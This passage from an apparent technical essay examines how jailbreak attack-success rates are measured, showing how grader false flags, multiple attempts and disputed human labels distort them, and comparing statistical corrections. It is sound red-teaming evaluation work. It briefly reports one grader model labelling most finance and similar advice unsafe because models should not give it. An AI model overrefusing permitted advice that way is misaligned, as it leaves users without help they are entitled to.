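False successes distort comparisons most when attacks make different numbers of attempts. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1% on both of these attacks:

| Attack | Attempts per request | Requests truly broken | Requests counted as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 28% |
| B | 90 | 10% | about 64% |

Attack A is actually 20 points better, but attack B appears to be 36 points better. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the ranking can reverse even when both attacks get the same number of attempts, if the grader's error rate differs between the two attacks' responses.

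Their experiments include a reversal of this kind. On one model, an attack limited to one response per request scored 32%, while another that could use up to 25 scored 64%. When both could use up to five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also altered how the second attack searched, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal. All four scores come from a grader whose errors nobody had measured on these responses, so some of the difference could be due to false flags.

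### Comparing the remedies

The simplest correction is to multiply the attack success rate by the grader's precision. When each response counts once, the result is

p × precision = θ·q1,

the share of all responses that are both harmful and flagged. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, this gives 0.09%. The method removes false flags but ignores missed harm, so the result is a lower estimate unless the evaluator also divides it by the sensitivity.

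*A Coin Flip for Safety* applies this correction to rates that count a request as broken if the grader flags any attempt, but the formula doesn't hold for those rates. Suppose there are 500 requests with 90 attempts each, and the model never responds harmfully to 400 of them but does in 5% of attempts on each of the other 100. The grader again has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%.

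If people read all 45,000 responses, they would find at least one harmful response for 99 requests, a true rate of 20%. The grader flags about 850 responses across 337 requests, so the published rate would be 67%. Of those flags, 405 are correct, a precision of 48%. Multiplying the published rate by the precision gives 32%, which is still far too high.

The correction fails because real flags bunch together, with about four on each truly broken request, while the false flags are spread thinly over many others. Only 29% of the flagged *requests* are truly broken, and multiplying 67% by that share gives the right answer. The corrected rate can also be too low. This happens if a few confusing requests produce most of the false flags, which makes precision per response lower than precision per request.

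**Having people confirm the flags** avoids this problem. If people read all 850 flagged responses, they would confirm about 98 of the 99 broken requests. The grader's misses hardly matter because most broken requests have several harmful responses, and the grader needs to catch only one. If each request had just one harmful response, the grader would miss a tenth of the broken requests.

To reduce the reading, people could pick 100 flagged requests at random and read all their flagged responses, about 250 in total. They would confirm about 29 of the requests, which gives a corrected rate of 20% with an interval of about 14% to 26%. If a test stops at its first flag and people reject that flag, the test has to resume, because a later attempt might succeed.

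**Requiring several flags** needs no further human labels once the evaluator has set the threshold. In the same example, the results are:

| Flags required | Safe requests counted as broken | Vulnerable requests counted as broken | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 99% | 67% |
| 2 | 23% | 96% | 37% |
| 3 | 6% | 87% | 22% |
| 4 | 1% | 73% | 16% |

Requiring three flags gives nearly the right rate, but only because the two kinds of error almost cancel. The best threshold depends on K, f and how often the model fails, so an evaluator can't reuse it for another test. The rule also changes what the rate measures, because a request that produced one truly harmful response in 90 attempts would no longer count.

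*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. The benefit of extra flags depends on whether they are independent. At 48% precision, two independent flags would have a 73% chance of including at least one correct flag. But in this example, only about 11% of requests with exactly two flags are truly broken, because the model never fails on most of them.

Asking a second grader to confirm each flag has the same weakness, because graders share mistakes. Two graders with false-positive rates of 1% would both flag only one harmless response in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But when three of the four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* misjudged a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

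**Correcting at the request level** treats all the attempts at a request as one test, with its own sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the request-level false-positive rate is about 60% and the sensitivity is 99%, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate is (67.5% − 59.5%)/0.40, or 20%.

Calculating the request-level false-positive rate from f is risky, because 90 attempts magnify any error in f. If the evaluator estimated f at 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be about 33%, and at 1.1% it would be about 12%. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 10,000 harmless labels, and the calculation would still assume that errors are independent.

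Measuring the errors on whole requests is safer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the complete procedure, including how it selects responses and combines verdicts. People can take a random sample of requests and decide for each whether any of its responses was harmful. The evaluator can then use these decisions as labels in PPI++, with the request as the unit. However, people must read all 90 responses to a request before deciding that none was harmful.

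Stratifying requests by the grader's verdict reduces that work. For most flagged requests, people read only the flagged responses. They read every response for a small random sample of the requests where the grader flagged nothing or people rejected every flag. In the example, sampling 50 such requests would mean reading up to 4,500 responses. If that is too many, the evaluator can publish the confirmed rate as a lower estimate and state that it excludes harm the grader missed.

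Even if every verdict were correct, a rate of 50% on the 50 requests Nguyen and colleagues used would have an interval of about 37% to 63%.

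## When human labels are themselves uncertain

Every correction so far treats the human label as the truth. But people often disagree about the same response, and the corrected rate then depends on whose labels the evaluator uses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people label the same 1,050 responses. One labeled 161 harmful and the other 103. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged 163. Its labels matched the first person's on 95.4% of responses, while the two people's labels matched on 92.6%.

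These totals imply that the first person confirmed 138 of the 163 flagged responses and called 23 of the unflagged ones harmful, while the second confirmed 94 and called 9 of the unflagged ones harmful. The grader flagged only 3.66% of all 41,944 responses, so flagged responses are overrepresented in the labelled sample and the results need to be weighted. If the sample was random within the flagged and unflagged groups, the estimated share of harmful responses would be 5.6% using the first person's labels and 3.1% using the second's.

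### Why people disagree

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give raters too little information to settle on one interpretation, from vague tasks, which don't clearly define the boundary between labels.

Definitions of harm are often vague. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 HarmBench conversations under several definitions, including ones published by OpenAI, Meta and MLCommons. For hate speech, switching definitions changed the label on at most 2% of conversations. For non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, it changed the label on 21% to 59%. Graders also interpret vague definitions differently. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues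 asked six graders about advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

Some harm is hard even for experts to recognise. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as mental-health counsellors. In one dialogue, a client admits to skipping classes, and the counsellor asks whether someone who wants to be a lawyer should behave like that. The expert annotators did not at first recognise this as blaming the client.

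Reasonable people differ on other responses. A client in the same study says coworkers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counsellor calls exclusion painful, then gently suggests there may be other explanations. The study rates this reply as mild gaslighting, but another reader could see it as ordinary counselling.

Many individual labels can change while the overall share of prompts labelled harmful stays about the same. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. They changed 15.2% of the labels from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the harmful share rose by only 2.9 points. A grader's sensitivity could still differ greatly depending on whether it is measured against the old or new labels.

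### Random mistakes

Suppose that people mislabel a random 5% of responses and that the grader is perfect. Of the 2,000 responses in the running example, 500 are harmful. People would label 475 of these harmful, along with 75 of the 1,500 harmless ones, for a total of 550, or 27.5% of all responses.

The perfect grader flags only 475 of the 550 responses that people call harmful, so its sensitivity appears to be 86%. It passes 1,425 of the 1,450 that people call harmless, so its specificity appears to be 98%. Its raw rate of 25% is right, but both Rogan–Gladen and PPI would change it to 27.5%.

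If people make random errors on a share e of responses, the rate they measure is

θ + e(1 − 2θ).

The second term matters most for safe models. With a 5% labeling error rate, a true rate of 1% would appear as 5.9%, and a perfect grader would appear to have 16% sensitivity. More labels would narrow the interval around 5.9% without moving it closer to 1%.

Medical researchers have the same problem with imperfect reference tests. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* compared tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on 623 patient samples. The usual reference, bacterial culture, misses some infections. Treating culture results as the truth made every other test look less sensitive and specific than it was.

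### Mistakes that people and graders share

Random human mistakes make a grader look worse than it is, but mistakes that humans and the grader share make it look better, which is more dangerous. For example, the grader and an annotator without the relevant expertise might both judge that a fluent set of instructions would work when it wouldn't. The table shows how the running example's grader, whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, would appear in three cases.

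| Human labels | Agreement | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| 5% mistakes, unrelated to the grader's | 86% | 79% | 89% | 27.5% |
| 5% mistakes, all on responses the grader also gets wrong | 95% | 95% | 95% | 27.5% |

The grader is the same in every row, but it looks best when the human raters make the same mistakes. We can't tell from the agreement figures alone which row applies. Adding more raters with the same background wouldn't help, because they would probably make those mistakes too.

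### High agreement with a low kappa

The *MHSafeEval* team checked its grader, GPT-4o-mini, against two experts on 100 dialogues. The grader scored harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counted as harmful. The team left out dialogues on which an expert gave a neutral verdict. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 75 | 63 |
| Harmful, missed | 7 | 4 |
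| Harmless, flagged | 5 | 14 |
| Harmless, unflagged | 4 | 9 |
| Agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |

In a third comparison, which counted a dialogue as harmful only if both experts did, agreement was 77.9% and kappa was 0.34.

Kappa is low despite the high agreement because nearly all the dialogues were harmful. Expert A called 90% of them harmful and the grader flagged 88%, so they would agree on about 80% by chance. A grader that flagged everything would have agreed with expert A on 90% of the dialogues, more than the real grader did.

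The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the grader. It caught over 91% of the dialogues that each expert called harmful, but it also flagged more than half of those that each called harmless. This false-positive rate is very uncertain because one expert called only 9 dialogues harmless and the other only 23.

The false-flag rate still matters because the test revises its attack up to five times and stops once the grader scores a dialogue 2 or higher. If each harmless dialogue had a 56% chance of a false flag and the errors were independent, five tries would produce at least one flag 98% of the time. A counsellor that never did harm would then have an attack success rate close to the published ones, which range from 91.4% to 99.7%. The experts confirmed 94% and 82% of the flagged dialogues they judged, so much of the harm was probably real, but the rates are weak evidence of which counsellor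 is safer.

Dropping neutral verdicts also inflates the grader's agreement with the experts, because the dialogues that receive them are the hardest to judge. Counting them all as disagreements would lower agreement to 79% with expert A and 72% with expert B.

Some researchers respond to a low kappa by using a version that adjusts for prevalence. Mishra and colleagues report an ordinary kappa of 0.66 between their two human raters and an adjusted one of 0.85. For yes-or-no labels, the adjusted version equals 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, so it adds no information beyond p.

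### When several ratings are defensible

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines responses that could reasonably get more than one label. Most studies use forced choice, which makes raters pick a single label even if they think two are defensible. Human raters and automated graders may make that choice differently.

Suppose 30% of raters think a response can only be called harmful, 40% think it can only be called harmless, and 30% would accept either label. If the last group picks "harmful" one time in five, 36% of raters call the response harmful and the majority label is "harmless". A grader could match this 30/40/30 split exactly but pick "harmful" four times in five when either label is acceptable. It would call the response harmful 54% of the time, and the check would usually count that as an error.

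The forced choices don't reveal the cause, because the same 36% would result if 36% of raters accepted only "harmful" and 64% accepted only "harmless". Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable.

They compared this with standard validation on 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as graders. Standard validation sometimes chose a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with the fuller ratings. A preprint version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives an example with toxic comments. Which grader matched people best depended on the share of raters choosing "not toxic or hard to say" who would also have accepted "toxic", which the forced-choice data can't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was best if it was 30% or more.

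The preprint also notes that PPI has the same problem, because it treats a single human rating as correct. Random sampling removes the grader's bias relative to the ratings people gave, but not the effect of how the question made them choose.

### More raters or more responses

With a fixed budget, collecting several ratings per response means labeling fewer responses. But if each person independently errs 5% of the time, the majority of three errs 0.7% of the time. The table shows how this tradeoff affects the estimate from human labels alone when the true rate is 25%. Typical error combines bias and sampling noise.

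| Ratings in all | Design | Bias, in points | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 responses, one rating each | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 67 responses, majority of three | 0.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 responses, one rating each | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 667 responses, majority of three | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With 200 ratings, it is better to label more responses. With 2,000, sampling noise is small enough that reducing the bias matters more.

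Extra ratings per item are more valuable for choosing a grader or deciding about individual responses. In the preprint's simulations, decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of grader more than any other change the researchers tested. With a "maybe" option, one rating per item did as well as three without it.

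A cheaper option is to get a second rating on a random part of the sample. If two people each make 5% random errors, they will disagree on 9.5% of responses. An evaluator who sees 9.5% disagreement can therefore infer the 5% error rate and correct the human-labeled rate of harmful responses from 27.5% to (27.5% − 5%)/0.90 = 25%. This assumes that people's errors are independent and equally common on harmful and harmless responses.

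In practice, raters' errors tend to cluster on difficult responses. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people rated each response, and individual ratings matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time. If every rating had the same independent chance of matching, the majority would have matched on about 89% of responses, but it matched on only 82.7%. A language model generated the dataset's labels, so some mismatches may be the model's errors rather than the raters'.

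### Adjudication and relabelling disagreements

In adjudication, a more expert person reviews the responses on which raters disagree. This saves expert time, but it can't correct a mistake that all the raters made. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, an adjudicator would review the 78 responses on which the two people disagreed, but none of the 93 that both called harmful.

Relabelling only the responses where people and the grader disagree, as the AI Security Leaderboard did, can raise agreement but never lower it. In the running example with 5% random human errors, the grader and people disagree on 14% of responses. A second reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would settle half of these in the grader's favour and raise agreement from 86% to 93%. Blind review prevents the reviewer from favouring the grader but doesn't remove this effect.

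In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a test for a respiratory bacterium disagreed with the reference on three of 58 specimens. After the researchers retested those three specimens with another method, the test's reported sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) takes a more careful approach. The researchers ran a third test on 86 disagreements, and it supported the new system in 55 of them. They didn't reclassify any result, because a third test used only on disagreements couldn't establish which result was right. Evaluators of language models can likewise publish the original counts and report the review separately. To correct the rate, they also need to relabel a random sample of the agreements, even though most of those labels will stay the same.

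### Keeping the spread of ratings

An evaluator can also keep the raters' disagreement instead of resolving it. PPI works without changes if Y is the share of raters who call a response harmful. The corrected rate is then the average share of raters who would call a response harmful.

For this target, one rating per response is the most precise design. Let B be the variance between responses in the share of raters who call them harmful, and W the average variance between raters on the same response. With R ratings in all and k per response, the variance of the average is

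(k·B + W)/R,

which is smallest at k = 1. But single ratings can't separate B from W, so showing how much people disagree requires at least two ratings on some responses.

An average harm rate of 30% could mean that all raters call the same 30% of responses harmful, or that 30% of raters call every response harmful. Publishing the rate at several cutoffs for how many raters must agree helps distinguish these cases. In the sample from Mishra and colleagues, 16% of responses were called harmful by at least one of the two raters, but only 9% by both.

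### Latent-class models

Latent-class models treat the true label as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement between raters. Dawid and Skene proposed a well-known version in 1979. Let a be each rater's sensitivity and b each rater's false-positive rate. If the three raters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, the probability that all of them say "harmful" is

θ·a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − θ)·b₁b₂b₃.

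The other seven patterns have similar formulas. Because the eight shares add up to one, only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (θ and two error rates for each rater). With two raters, there would be only three independent shares for five unknowns.

The independence assumption is essential. Suppose an evaluator combines labels from a person who errs at random 5% of the time and from two copies of the running example's grader. Because the copies always agree, the best fit takes their verdict as the truth. The estimated true rate is then 30%, both copies appear perfect, and every disagreement counts as the person's error, so the person's error rate appears to be 14%.

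Different language models share training data and make some of the same mistakes. Repeated ratings from one model are also far from independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten such ratings contained as much information as one or two independent ones. Assuming independence made the estimated error rates too low and the intervals too narrow.

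Researchers can model the dependence, but this adds unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that three yes-or-no results can't identify all the error rates and dependences, so researchers have to assume some of them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and can then give only a range for the unknown quantities. When an evaluator needs only the rate and has reliable human labels on a random sample, PPI requires weaker assumptions.

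### Letting the procedure define the target

Some researchers let a documented procedure define what counts as harmful and reject the idea of a truth beyond the labels. Some medical testing works this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* uses the term "positive percent agreement" for agreement with a named comparison method, and follow-up tests of cases where the methods disagree don't change the published figures.

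Berlin and Swanda take this approach further. They write a detailed definition of each type of harm (over 300 lines for harassment) and have a language model apply it. People decide what each category should include instead of labelling each conversation. When three people applied the full definition of non-violent crime, they disagreed with each other about the user's intent in 30% of conversations. Three language models from different companies disagreed in 8%. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such long rules in mind and fall back on intuition.

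A written procedure makes a rate reproducible and settles many borderline cases, but consistent labels can still be wrong. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed with each other about intent, and found systematic mistakes by the annotators. Their review couldn't reveal mistakes that both groups made, because it covered only disagreements. If a language model's labels become the standard, a grader that makes the same mistakes as that model will appear more accurate than it is.

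The procedural view works best when the category is vague. A definition can settle whether harsh criticism of a politician counts as harassment, but it can't settle whether instructions for making a toxin would work, which is a question of fact. An evaluator can still publish the share of responses that trained annotators judged dangerous, but needs experts or tests that can check the instructions before claiming how many would actually help an attacker.
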